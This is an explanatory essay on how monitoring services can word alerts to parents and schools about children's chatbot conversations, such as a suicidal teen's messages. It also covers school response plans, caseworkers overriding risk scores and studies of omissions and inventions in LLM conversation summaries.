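Suppose a 16-year-old called Daniel types "keep thinking about taking all of moms pills" at 9:52 on a Wednesday evening. The chatbot gives him the number of 988, the U.S. suicide and crisis line, and asks if he is safe. He answers "not tonight. just cant stop thinking about it" and closes the app. At 10:15 his mother, who is a safe person to tell, gets this:

> A recent prompt from your child's account may be related to self-harm. Tap for resources.

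She can't tell whether Daniel wrote it tonight or last week, or whether he is in danger or reading Sylvia Plath for school. (OpenAI's list of what its notifications to parents may contain doesn't include a time either.) The notice improves as the sender adds each missing part:

| Part added | New words | What his mother gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time | "At 9:52 tonight" | She knows it happened less than half an hour ago |
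| Severity | "Please go and check on Daniel now" | She knows it can't wait until breakfast |
| Certainty | "A trained reviewer read the conversation and took it seriously, but could be wrong" | She goes upstairs to find out, without assuming the worst |
| Paraphrase | "he keeps thinking about taking an overdose of your medicine" | She knows what to lock up |
| The chatbot's reply | "The chatbot has given Daniel that number too" | She knows he has somewhere else to turn |
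| First step | "Ask Daniel if he has taken anything" | She has something to do in the first minute |
| Whom to call | "call 911", "call or text 988" | She doesn't have to search for a number |

Arranged for someone in a hurry, the whole alert might read:

> Please go and check on Daniel now. At 9:52 tonight, he told the chatbot that he keeps thinking about taking an overdose of your medicine. He also said he would not do it tonight. A trained reviewer read the conversation and took it seriously, but could be wrong. Ask Daniel if he has taken anything. If he has, or if you can't find him, call 911. If he hasn't, stay with him and lock up all the medicine in the house. You can ask him directly if he is thinking about suicide. Asking will not put the idea in his head. To talk to someone at any hour, call or text 988. The chatbot has given Daniel that number too. He knows we are sending you this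 message.

These 129 words take about half a minute to read. A locked phone should show only the first sentence, because a younger sister might see the screen.

An alert's severity rating can be wrong. Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* (2026) describes tests of Alongside, the school chatbot that asks pupils to confirm a concern. The system labeled at least one disclosure of suicidal thoughts "Risk Level: None", and a counselor skimming the dashboard might have missed it. A paraphrase of the disclosure beside the label would give the counselor a chance to notice the mismatch.

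The same parts work in an alert to a manager. It could open with the time and the threat: "At 3:10 p.m. on Tuesday, someone on your team pasted about 40 customers' names and phone numbers into a public chatbot." It could then include a note that software found the records and nobody has checked them, and a request for the manager to have the employee delete the chat and to tell whoever handles data protection. It doesn't need to include anything else the employee typed.

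### Whether to quote the monitored person

The alert paraphrases Daniel because his mother can act without his exact words. She needs to know about the medicine and that he said "not tonight". If he also told the chatbot about a breakup, he can tell her himself or keep it private. Seeing his own words on his mother's phone could make him feel more betrayed than a short description would. A quotation is also easy to repeat to relatives or bring up in an argument.

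On the other hand, a paraphrase gives the mother someone else's interpretation of her son's words. She knows how he talks and might recognize a joke or a song lyric that a reviewer would take literally. Paraphrases can also make a remark sound more definite than it was, especially if an AI model writes them.

When the alert concerns a threat to other people, the exact words matter much more, because the recipient often has the power to punish. One example is the 13-year-old in Tennessee whom police arrested over a chat message. Lurye reports that her friends had been teasing her about her tan and calling her Mexican, which she isn't, and that one asked what she was planning for Thursday. She answered that on Thursday they would kill all the Mexicans. A paraphrase such as "pupil threatened to kill Mexicans on Thursday" would be accurate but would make her sound dangerous. Quoting only her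 message would be little better, because the reader also needs to see the teasing and the question that came before it.

It is reasonable to paraphrase by default when the danger is to the monitored person, and quote when the exact words could change what the reader does. A quotation should include enough of the surrounding conversation to make sense, such as the line about Ohio that follows "i wont be here for the exam".

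Alongside avoids part of the problem by letting the pupil add to the alert. In Common Sense Media's tests, Alongside's chatbot told the pupil that the school counselor would see only the answers to a set of safety questions, and none of the earlier chat. It then asked whether the pupil wanted to add a message. This gives the pupil some control over how the counselor first hears what is wrong, though a very distressed pupil may not want to write anything.

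### Writing for a frightened reader

A frightened parent may take in only the first line or two, so Daniel's alert opens with the most urgent instruction and gives the others in the order his mother will need them. It avoids terms the company uses but she wouldn't understand, such as "prompt", "flagged" and "policy violation". It also leaves out probabilities such as "46% of alerts like this are true", which are useful to a school choosing software but which she doesn't need to interpret while she is on the stairs.

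The alert tells her that asking about suicide is safe. It includes this because many parents fear that asking will plant the idea, and research has found no sign that it does. It might also help to warn her against some understandable reactions. Taking Daniel's phone away could cut him off from the friends or the crisis line he would turn to, and "Why did you tell a chatbot and not me?" is a hard question to answer at that moment.

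Less serious alerts should sound less serious. For the girl who wasn't sleeping, the alert need only read, "This is not an emergency. You could ask how she has been sleeping." If every message begins with "now", parents will soon stop believing it. Meta's topic report, which comes with conversation starters, has the right tone for this kind of message.

In a crisis, a phone call is better than any written alert because the parent can ask questions. Common Sense Media's testers simulated crises on Alongside and Sonar, using accounts for children aged 8 to 15. On Sonar, trained coaches text with young people and an AI system suggests replies. In both tests, a person phoned the account's guardian and notified the school within 15 minutes of the first disclosure. Sonar's coach told the young person about the call and kept texting with them. When Sonar calls a parent, it also encourages them to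 save a direct number for later questions.

These were a few staged crises, and the speed could differ on a busy night. Sonar's coaches handle an average of about 15 active conversations an hour at peak times, and sometimes 30 or more. A company with millions of users would need a far larger staff to phone every family, but it could reserve calls for the most urgent cases. The person calling can also decide that a parent shouldn't be told, which matters for the 15-year-old who is afraid of his father.

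### What happens without a plan

Even a well-written alert can do harm if its recipient has no good way to respond. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024), a 2023 RAND report republished in a journal, examines what schools do with alerts. Lynsay Ayer, Benjamin Boudreaux and colleagues interviewed dozens of school staff, parents and others.

Some staff and health care providers described cases in which the software had identified a pupil at imminent risk of suicide whom the school's other programs would probably have missed. These accounts, which CSBA's *New research explores the use of AI tools in identifying students* summarizes for California school boards, are the study's strongest argument for monitoring. They deserve some weight because they come from people close to the cases. But those people can't know what would have happened without the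 alert, and a dramatic rescue is easier to remember than an alert that needlessly embarrassed a pupil.

Paige, Boudreaux and Ayer (2024) explain in *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide*, an essay for Time, that the software only raises the alert. Schools decide how to respond, and their responses varied. A teacher told them that the school had suspended a pupil with a mental health problem instead of sending the pupil to a counselor. On weekends and holidays, many schools automatically passed alerts about suicide risk to the police because no staff were there to read them.

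Nobody had measured whether any of this helped. Paige and colleagues knew of no study that had followed flagged pupils to see whether they were at risk, or looked for at-risk pupils the software had missed. Nobody had documented how many flagged pupils got care or how many had a violent encounter with the police. In January 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics still found too little data to judge how well such software identifies pupils at risk of suicide.

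Alerts also need people to answer them. Boudreaux told reporters, in a story carried by The Independent, that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school with too few counselors. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides* (2024), which draws on a New York Times investigation, describes a director who spent about a quarter of her working hours on alerts. Another Missouri district, New Franklin, has about 400 pupils and has had hundreds of thousands of alerts since 2022, according to The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. That is at least 500 per pupil, and no counselor could respond carefully to each one. Still, the district's technology director says the software has helped staff identify pupils who may have considered self-harm.

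The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software* (2022) says that identifying pupils without offering them support achieves nothing at best and leads to a harmful response at worst. Student Privacy Compass, a website about pupils' data, therefore advises schools to have enough mental health staff, a response plan and written policies before they acquire the software. A school that buys the software before making these preparations has to decide how to respond during its first emergency.

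### Arrests and police checks

After her arrest in Tennessee, the girl spent the night in a cell. In a lawsuit against the school system, her parents say they had to wait until the following day to speak to her, Lurye reports. She later told her mother she had thought her parents hated her. A court put her under house arrest for eight weeks, sent her to an alternative school for 20 days and required her to have a psychological evaluation. Two years later, she was still terrified of running into one of the officers who had arrested her.

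Better software might have recognized the joke, but so might a counselor who had half an hour to read the conversation and talk to the girl. Tennessee's reporting law limited the school's discretion, but it covers threats of mass violence against a school. The girl hadn't mentioned a school, so someone who read the whole exchange might have decided that the law didn't apply. If a plan sends every alert about violence straight to the police, nobody has a chance to make that judgment first.

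Some alerts bypass the school. A lawyer in Florida told Lurye about a teenager who joked about school shootings in a private Snapchat story. Snapchat's software detected the joke, the company alerted the FBI, and police arrested the girl at school within hours. A company that can't tell whether a shooting threat is a joke has some reason to report it, because people could die if it ignores a real one. It is then even more important that someone who receives the report finds out what the child meant before making an arrest.

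Police do checks after hours mainly because schools lack staff at those times. A counselor who works 40 hours a week is off duty for the other 128, and teenagers reveal many of their worries at night. Sonar says 77% of its young users text late at night or early in the morning. The Pitch reports that districts in Missouri often rely on local police to check on pupils outside school hours, whereas Lawrence let its less urgent alerts wait until the next workday.

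If a child may already have taken an overdose and nobody answers, calling the police is right, because they can reach the house in minutes and force a locked door. But Paige and colleagues warn that officers may not be the best people to help a child in a mental health crisis, and that an encounter can turn violent, with a greater risk for young people of color. If a message is worrying but shows no sign of immediate danger, it is better to start by phoning a safe relative. A school can only do that if it has someone on duty and knows whom to call.

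### What school staff needed from a dashboard

Adrian, Coifman and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk*, asked school staff what they would need before they could use this kind of information. They tested a prototype called Quinn, which estimated pupils' suicide risk from their social media posts and showed the results on a dashboard. In early 2018, nine counselors, nurses and other staff tried it with made-up data, thinking aloud as they worked.

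All nine could find the pupils and their risk levels. Two thirds correctly identified earlier suicide risk, but only about half flagged the worrying posts. Most found it harder than they had expected to pick out posts from a particular period. They could see who was at risk but had trouble finding out why and when, which they would need to know before talking to the pupil. They gave the dashboard an average usability score of 54 out of 100, with individual scores ranging from 22.5 to 75. A score above 70 counts as acceptable.

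A better screen would have fixed only part of this. Of the staff's 350 comments, 161 were about the school itself, including its resources, culture and ways of working. Staff wanted to know how the system would fit into their work and how they would share information with the district, therapists outside the school and crisis services. They also wanted clearer rules on confidentiality. One clinician worried that the dashboard would give the impression that someone was always watching over the pupils, when often nobody would be.

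Adrian and colleagues also surveyed 111 students at a private high school. One said that young people joke about suicide to relieve stress and that the software might take a joke the wrong way. Another expected students to stop using social media if they didn't trust the software to keep their posts confidential. Students and staff still saw advantages over what their schools already did, such as finding a student in trouble without waiting for them to ask for help.

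A laboratory test of a prototype with nine people can't show how often schools have these problems, and the participants were looking at social media posts, not conversations with an AI. But they named much the same difficulties with workload and confidentiality as Ayer and colleagues' interviewees did in schools that were already using monitoring software.

### When caseworkers overrule a risk score

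Some products give the overseer a number instead of a message. Of the school monitoring companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied, 29% produced risk scores for pupils, according to UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*. A counselor who gets a score has to decide how much to trust it. Child-welfare workers have made similar decisions for years, and researchers have studied how well they do.

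In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call screeners decide which hotline reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a computer tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records about the family. If the score for a child's risk of entering foster care is 18 or higher, a screener can decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

For a while, a technical fault caused the tool to miscalculate some scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied whether screeners noticed. The researchers calculated what each score should have been and compared it with what the screeners saw and did. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

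Screeners often corrected for the mistakes, especially when a score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher, but only about 30% of the others. Their judgment seems to have been good, because after an investigation the agency provided services in more than half of the underrated cases, compared with 15% of the others.

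Screeners were less successful with scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool labeled as needing a supervisor's approval to drop. They investigated 57% of the reports that had that label only because of the fault, compared with about 45% of reports overall. Some of those families may have needed an investigation anyway, but the false label probably influenced some decisions. This suggests that school staff may find it easier to act on a danger the software missed than to dismiss a false alarm marked "urgent".

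De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why the screeners did so well. The screeners had the caller's account and could look up the original records, which were correct even when the score wasn't. They also had time to examine this information, had learned the job before the tool existed, and were free to disagree with it. The researchers couldn't vary these conditions to see which mattered, and screeners who have always worked with a score might rely on it more.

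In 2022 Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues analyzed screening decisions in Allegheny County and interviewed the workers. They found that the tool alone would have produced a wider gap between Black and white children than the workers did, because the workers considered the whole case and adjusted for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* (2022) repeated the calculations with corrected data and reached the same main conclusion. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), based on observations of meetings and interviews with 20 child-welfare staff, also notes that screeners reduced the tool's racial bias by overriding it.

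The best evidence that such a score can help is a randomized trial reported in *Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025). It took place in a large Colorado county where teams of about five social workers decide together which reports to investigate. For 17 months from November 2020, teams could see a risk score for some randomly chosen families but not for others. The trial included 4,681 children.

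Children in the group with scores had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the teams didn't investigate more families overall. They also did 0.05 standard deviations better on an index combining six kinds of hospital visit associated with abuse or neglect. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046), so other counties may not see an effect of the same size.

The score summarized the family's history but not the new allegation, which someone read aloud before the team looked at the score. The teams' discussion notes suggest that seeing the history in one number let them pay more attention to what had changed in the family. The teams with scores didn't simply investigate the children with the highest ones, and Grimon and Mills estimate that they did better than the algorithm would have alone.

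The trial also shows how easily people can misread a score. A score of 15 out of 20 meant a 14% chance that the child would enter foster care within two years, though it sounds more alarming than that. A score of 20 meant a 48% chance. The screen showed these percentages, yet the teams seem to have discussed only the score from 1 to 20. An alert should therefore describe the danger in words rather than give a bare number.

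### What lets people overrule a machine

Caseworkers know a great deal about families in trouble, even if they know nothing about AI. Adding "please use your own judgment" to an alert is unlikely to make a parent's or teacher's judgment as good as theirs. Parents and teachers also need some of the conditions that caseworkers have.

Someone who sees only a flagged sentence can either believe it or ignore it. A counselor who can also read the lines around it, ask a teacher what the class is reading and talk to the pupil can check it against other evidence. A parent usually knows the most about the child independently of the log but has little experience judging suicide risk, so an alert should tell parents how to reach a trained person. The 988 line takes calls from worried relatives as well as from people in crisis.

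They also need time to use that information. The Colorado teams often had only minutes for each report, but one member could look up records while another took notes. A school can make time by sending fewer non-urgent alerts and setting deadlines that match the danger, such as ten minutes for a possible overdose and the next school day for a gloomy poem.

Finally, staff need permission to disagree with an alert. Reason describes a counselor who felt she had to call the police after receiving one. A written rule could have specified when she had to call. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* gives an example of such rules for a hypothetical tool that predicts pupils' suicide risk. Counselors can override it, its output stays out of official student records, and schools can't use it for discipline.

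Staff who are free to overrule alerts may dismiss real ones. One safeguard is to let any staff member treat an alert as more serious than its label, but require a second person to agree before anyone closes an urgent one. This resembles Allegheny's rule about supervisors. Requiring a second person will make some false alarms last longer. The evidence from Allegheny suggests that this person should read the conversation rather than rely on the label.

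### A response plan on one page

District Administration, a magazine for school leaders, lists RAND's advice to schools. It includes consulting families, coordinating the staff who respond, limiting the role of the police and tracking what happens to pupils after an alert. In RAND's *Equity and Social Policy* (2024), Jessica Welburn Paige suggests that parents ask who gets notified, whether an alert becomes part of their child's record and whether the police could get involved. A school should be able to answer by handing them a page like this one, which is a proposal for an invented high school:

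| Question | Plan |
| --- | --- |
| Who receives alerts? | The counselor, by phone call and text if urgent and by email if not. |
| Who is the backup? | The school nurse, if the counselor hasn't answered within five minutes. After another five minutes, the district's on-call clinician. |
| What hours do they cover? | The counselor and nurse cover 7:30 a.m. to 4 p.m. on school days. The on-call clinician covers all other hours, including holidays, for urgent alerts. Other alerts wait until the next school day. |
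| What happens first? | The counselor talks to the pupil in private: "I got a message that made me worry about you. How are things?" The counselor asks directly about suicide if the alert concerns it, and asks whether home is safe before calling a parent. Out of hours, the clinician phones the emergency contact whom the pupil chose. |
| What record do staff keep? | When the alert came, who responded and when, whether the concern was real, and what followed, including any contact with police. They keep this apart from the pupil's school record and do not use it for punishment. |
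| When do they call outside help? | 988 or a local crisis team if the pupil is thinking about suicide and staff need help. 911 if the pupil has been hurt, is about to be, or may be in danger and can't be found. Child protection if someone may be abusing the pupil. Police about a threat to others once a counselor has read the conversation around it, or immediately if the danger is immediate or the law requires it. |

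A family's plan can be much shorter. Daniel and his mother might agree that alerts go to her, and then to his aunt if his mother doesn't respond within ten minutes. His mother would set her phone to let urgent alerts ring at night, and they would agree that she will first come and talk to him, not take away his phone. She doesn't need to keep a record unless a doctor or therapist would find one useful.

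The on-call clinician is the expensive part of the school's plan, so a small district may have to share one with neighboring districts. If it can't pay for one, it could have the software company phone the pupil's chosen contact outside school hours. It should also tell pupils and families plainly that no one at the school reads alerts at night, so that a pupil who types a message asking for help at 1 a.m. doesn't wait for the school to answer.

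## Writing summaries that are true to the log

An alert like the one about Daniel covers a single moment, and an ordinary week triggers no alerts. An overseer who wants more than a list of topics will read a summary, usually written by an AI model. The 81-word summary of the sleepless 14-year-old's week was accurate because it was invented along with the log. A model that had to write it from the 11,900-word log could make several kinds of mistakes, and her father would have no transcript to check it against.

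### How a model writes a summary

A language model receives the log and an instruction, such as "Summarize this conversation for a parent", as one sequence of tokens. It writes the summary one token at a time. At each step, it calculates how likely every possible next token is, given the instruction, the log and the summary so far, and picks one of the likelier ones. Training makes accurate sentences likely most of the time, but no step compares a finished sentence with the log unless the designer adds one.

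The log of the girl's week is about 16,000 tokens long, which current models can process all at once. For longer logs, or to save money, a company may split the log into parts, have the model summarize each part, and then have it summarize the summaries. The second step can't recover details that the first left out. If the model reduces Thursday to "she got help shortening her history essay", the final summary will miss the three sleepless nights.

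The sleep remark is easy to lose even when the chats are summarized only once, because a summary of the week's main topics would reasonably leave it out.

### Six kinds of error

In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020), Joshua Maynez and colleagues introduced a distinction, used in much later research, between summaries that distort what is in the source and summaries that add things that aren't in it. Summaries of conversations can contain further errors, because the summarizer has to keep track of who said what and change "I" to "she". *DIAL-SUMMER* (Ramnath, Chitsazan and colleagues, 2026) lists ten kinds of error, including omissions.

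Six errors matter most to an overseer. To show them all, the table adds two details to the girl's week: a joke about the friend on Monday, and a history essay that opens with an imagined soldier's diary.

| Error | In the log | In the summary | What her father might wrongly do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invention | nothing about food | "She has been skipping meals." | watch her at dinner and ask about an eating disorder |
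| Wrong speaker | the chatbot offers to shorten the next paragraph | "She asked it to shorten the rest of her essay." | accuse her of cheating |
| Lost joke or negation | "gonna murder her lol. jk im not even gonna text her" | "She threatened to kill a friend." | call the school |
| Fiction reported as fact | the soldier writes that he will run away tonight | "She wrote that she plans to run away." | lock the doors |
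| Overstatement | "havent slept in 3 nights" | "She suffers from insomnia." | ask a doctor for sleeping pills |
| Omission | the same remark | nothing | nothing |

Her father will probably confront the girl about any of the first five errors, which at least gives her a chance to object, but nobody has a reason to bring up what the summary omitted.

Ramnath and colleagues also count it as an error if a summary states as fact something a person typed. This matters for teenagers, who exaggerate. "She wrote that she had not slept for three nights" is more accurate than "She has not slept for three nights", because she may only have slept badly.

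A summary can also identify every object and person correctly and still be wrong about what they mean. *AI is being used in social services* (Sleep, Maitra and colleagues, 2025) describes a child protection worker in the Australian state of Victoria who used ChatGPT to draft documents. ChatGPT referred to a doll that someone had used for sexual purposes as an "age-appropriate toy". A check for missing facts might have passed the draft because it mentioned the doll, but the draft presented a sign of danger as something reassuring.

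### How to measure faithfulness

The usual method is to split a summary into single claims and check each one against the source. Suppose a model writes this about the girl's week:

> She used the chatbot on four days. On Monday she asked how to answer a friend who had told others her secret, and the chatbot suggested waiting a day. On Tuesday she began getting help with a history essay. The chatbot outlined the argument and wrote her opening paragraph. On Thursday she was still working on the essay. The chatbot shortened a paragraph and offered to shorten the next one.

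It contains ten claims:

1. She used the chatbot on four days.
2. She asked on Monday how to answer a friend.
3. The friend had told others her secret.
4. The chatbot suggested waiting a day.
5. She began getting help with a history essay on Tuesday.
6. The chatbot outlined the argument.
7. The chatbot wrote her opening paragraph.
8. She was still working on the essay on Thursday.
9. The chatbot shortened a paragraph.
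10. It offered to shorten the next one.

Suppose a father reads a summary of his daughter's conversations with an AI, and the summary makes ten claims. The log supports all of them except the seventh, which says the AI wrote her paragraphs, when she wrote them herself. The summary therefore scores 90% for accuracy. Deleting the false claim would raise the score to 100%, but her father would still not know that she isn't sleeping.

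Finding omissions requires a separate test that starts from the log. Someone lists the facts that a good summary should contain and counts how many of them appear. If this week's list has five facts (the quarrel, the advice to wait, the essay, her writing her own paragraphs, and the sleepless nights), the summary covers three of them, or 60%. This score is more informative, but it still gives the chatbot's advice as much weight as the sleepless nights. An overseer needs some facts to be compulsory, so that a summary fails if it omits any of them.

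*Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation* (2025) notes that early methods for scoring long answers mostly measured whether the stated facts were right and neglected what was missing. One reason is that an omitted fact leaves nothing in the summary to check, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) explains. It proposes changing a fact in the log, such as replacing "havent slept in 3 nights" with "slept fine all week", and calculating how likely the model would be to write the same summary from the altered log. A summary that mentions the sleepless nights becomes much less likely, so if the likelihood barely changes, the summary probably left them out.

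Checking thousands of summaries by hand is expensive, so researchers usually have another AI model do it and then compare a sample of its verdicts with people's. People don't fully agree with each other, though, particularly about what is important enough to include.

### Error rates of current models

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, applied both tests to 28 models. Each model summarized 1,800 conversations, from short everyday chats to long meetings, with the plain instruction to summarize the conversation above. An AI model drew up the lists of key facts, and the researchers ruled on those it had second thoughts about. A second AI model checked the summaries against the lists and the conversations. Here are the results for five of the 28:

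| Model | Everyday chats: key facts included | Everyday chats: claims supported | Meetings: key facts included | Meetings: claims supported |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 82% | 93% | 81% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 93% | 62% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86% | 94% | 54% | 97% |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 94% | 37% | 98% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 57% | 89% | 21% | 97% |

The models differ far more in what they leave out than in what they get wrong. GPT-4.1-nano, a small, cheap model, omitted four fifths of the key facts from meetings, yet the conversations supported 97% of its claims. Its faithfulness score is almost the same as GPT-5's, so a company that compared only those scores would not see how much GPT-4.1-nano leaves out.

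Everyday chats had the lowest share of supported claims for nearly every model, although they were short and simple. Even when 93% of claims are supported, about half of ten-claim summaries would contain at least one unsupported claim if errors occurred independently (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%). In practice errors probably cluster in a few summaries, so the share with any errors would be lower.

A teenager's log is informal, like the everyday chats, and the girl's week of entries is longer than the average meeting in the study, so it might have both problems.

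Reasoning models, which write out working notes before they answer, included more of the key facts but were no more faithful. The reasoning version of Qwen3-235B included 69% of the key facts overall, compared with 60% for the non-reasoning version, but the share of supported claims was slightly lower, at 94% compared with 95%.

The scores depend on the AI checker, which Zhou and colleagues compared with graduate students' verdicts on 120 summaries. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported ones, was 87%. Over the whole study it rejected only about 5% of claims, so it can't have wrongly rejected many more than 5% of the supported ones. If the sample the students judged was typical, the checker must have caught only about 74% to 79% of unsupported claims, which means that even the best checker in the study probably missed at least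 a fifth of them.

All 28 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well omit less. Telling the model what a parent needs to know might also help. But the lists contained what seemed important in general, and might have left out a remark about sleep in the middle of an essay.

The conversations in *DIAL-SUMMER* are closer to a chatbot log. Ramnath and colleagues had the model Llama 3.3 70B summarize 192 conversations between people and an AI assistant, on subjects such as recipes and television shows. Trained annotators marked every error and found that 70% of the summaries contained at least one distortion or invention, 30% skipped at least one whole turn of the conversation, and 21% presented something a speaker had said as fact. These rates are high partly because the annotators were strict. For example, they counted changing "mushroom" to "tofu" as an error, which few parents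 would care about.

The skipped turns were mostly in the middle of the conversation, while invented material tended to come at the end of the summary, where the model often added its own closing comment. Designers could guard against these additions with little effort by telling the model to stop after the last fact, or by deleting a final sentence that has no source in the log.

The clearest evidence from another field concerns overstatement. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original scientific texts. They looked for three changes: dropping a number or a limit on who was studied, moving from the past tense to the present, and turning a finding into advice. In a summary of the girl's week, the same changes would turn "On Thursday she wrote that she had not slept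 for three nights" into "She has trouble sleeping and should see a doctor".

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told the models to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o and from 46 to 87 for DeepSeek, but fell from 31 to 24 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries of medical articles as in human experts' summaries of the same articles. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a follow-up, found that models rate sweeping scientific claims more highly than laypeople do, which may be why they write so many.

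Broad conclusions can be right, and Peters and Chin-Yee didn't judge whether the evidence justified them. Chat logs also differ from medical abstracts. Still, adding "be accurate" to the instruction may not help.

None of these studies tested summaries of children's chats for parents, so a father can't use their rates to predict how often his daughter's weekly report will be wrong. The rates do suggest that he should worry more about what the report leaves out than about what it makes up. Evaluations of medical summaries suggest the same, though less consistently. In one cited in *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), clinicians found 46 omissions and only 5 inventions in 147 AI summaries of patients' charts. In another cited there, 47% of GPT-4's summaries of emergency visits had omissions and 42% had inventions.

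### Summaries that busy people already rely on

Social workers in Britain have quickly adopted AI tools that record a conversation, transcribe it and draft the official record. Last year, 85 local authorities used one of these tools, according to *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026). The article is about a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, where Parker is an associate director. The institute carried out 39 interviews, mostly with social workers, across 17 local authorities.

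Most of the social workers liked the tools. Some had halved the time they spent on documents, and others said they could pay more attention to the person in front of them because they weren't taking notes. In *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, a webinar held by CELCIS, a Scottish center for children's care, the director of social work at Scotland's Dumfries and Galloway Council said staff in a pilot saved up to nine hours a week. These are large benefits for people who were working unpaid overtime, so it isn't realistic to advise them not to use AI summaries.

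But the interviews also turned up serious errors. One tool added suicidal thoughts to the record of a client who, according to the social worker, had never mentioned any. The social worker noticed and deleted the passage before it reached the official file. In another case, a record covered the weather or somebody's pets when the important point was that a child's parents were arguing intensely at home.

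Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* quotes a social worker who had seen AI errors, including wrong names and a passage about someone's cat, left on a child's file because a colleague hadn't proofread it properly. Some social workers spent two minutes checking a draft, while others checked every line and saved no time. Nobody admitted to missing errors in their own records, though several worried about their colleagues'. Oliver Bruff, one of the researchers, told the CELCIS webinar that it is hard to say how often errors occur because councils mostly measure the time saved.

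People also overstate things when they summarize. CARE (2026), a charity, wrote that false warnings of suicidal thoughts had appeared in official records "in some cases", but Bruff described one such warning, which the social worker had removed in time.

Doctors use similar tools, called AI scribes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined tests of 20 scribes that the Canadian province had approved. The tests used two simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient, according to Ars Technica's *Your doctor's AI notetaker may be making things up, Ontario audit finds* (2026). All 20 scribes made at least one error. Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) reports that 12 recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health.

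Two conversations are too few to give a reliable error rate, and the scribes have probably improved since the tests, which took place before the province recommended the scribes to doctors in 2024. Scribes can also mishear speech, a problem that typed chats don't have. Still, 17 out of 20 is a bad result for the kind of detail that a parent or counselor would most want, and the province recommended the scribes even though the tests had already revealed these errors.

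No one checked Apple's news summaries before they reached the public. In late 2024 its phones began condensing news alerts into a line or two. Some users received a summary under the BBC's logo that falsely said Luigi Mangione, accused of killing UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025) lists two more false summaries, one saying that Luke Littler had won a darts final before it was played and another that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay. The BBC complained in December, and Apple didn't respond until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. Apple then switched off the summaries for news and entertainment apps.

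In most of these cases, whoever caught the error already knew what the original said. The social worker had been in the room, and the BBC had published the news. The Ontario tests used conversations whose contents the testers could check. A father who reads a summary of his daughter's chats has none of these advantages, so he will catch only errors that seem implausible. He might doubt a claim that she threatened to kill a friend because it seems unlike her, but he won't notice if the summary leaves something out.

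Some errors show up only when many summaries are compared, so even a reader who knows the original log can miss them. LSE's *AI tools risk downplaying women’s health needs in social care* (2025) reports that Google's model Gemma played down women's physical and mental problems, compared with men's, when it summarized care notes. If a summarizer did the same with teenagers' logs, girls' parents would get calmer reports than boys' parents for the same messages. A company can test for this by changing only the child's name and pronouns in a log and comparing the two summaries.

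### Remedies

**Quotations linked to the log.** The summarizer quotes the line that supports each claim, and an ordinary text search checks that the line is in the log. This rules out invented quotations and makes it easy to spot when a claim names the wrong speaker. In the worked example, the summarizer would have trouble finding a line to support the claim that the chatbot wrote her opening paragraph.

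A genuine quotation can still fail to support the claim beside it. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) found that AI agents writing reports from sources frequently state conclusions simpler than the evidence they cite. For example, a summary could quote the real log line "gonna murder her lol" to support "She threatened to kill a friend", even if the girl was joking. Links should therefore lead to the surrounding lines as well as the quotation. Because links also expose the girl's own words, in a family that has chosen a sparse report, she and a trained reviewer could be able to open them, but not her father.

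**Fixed fields instead of free prose.** A form makes the model answer the same questions every week:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Sleep | Thursday, 11:50 p.m.: wrote that she had not slept for three nights |
| Friends | Monday: asked for advice about a disagreement |
| Schoolwork | Tuesday to Thursday: help with a history essay, including shortening paragraphs she had written |
| Contact with strangers | nothing found |
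| Danger to herself or others | nothing found |

The model is less likely to leave out the sleep remark here, because it has to look for it. But a problem that has no field may be left out completely, and "nothing found" could reassure a father more than it should. Forms don't prevent errors by themselves. The note-taking tools that English councils are trying out already fill in standard templates, according to *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and Salter, 2026). None of the studies above compared forms with free prose, so the case for fields rests on the reasoning that a compulsory question is harder to skip.

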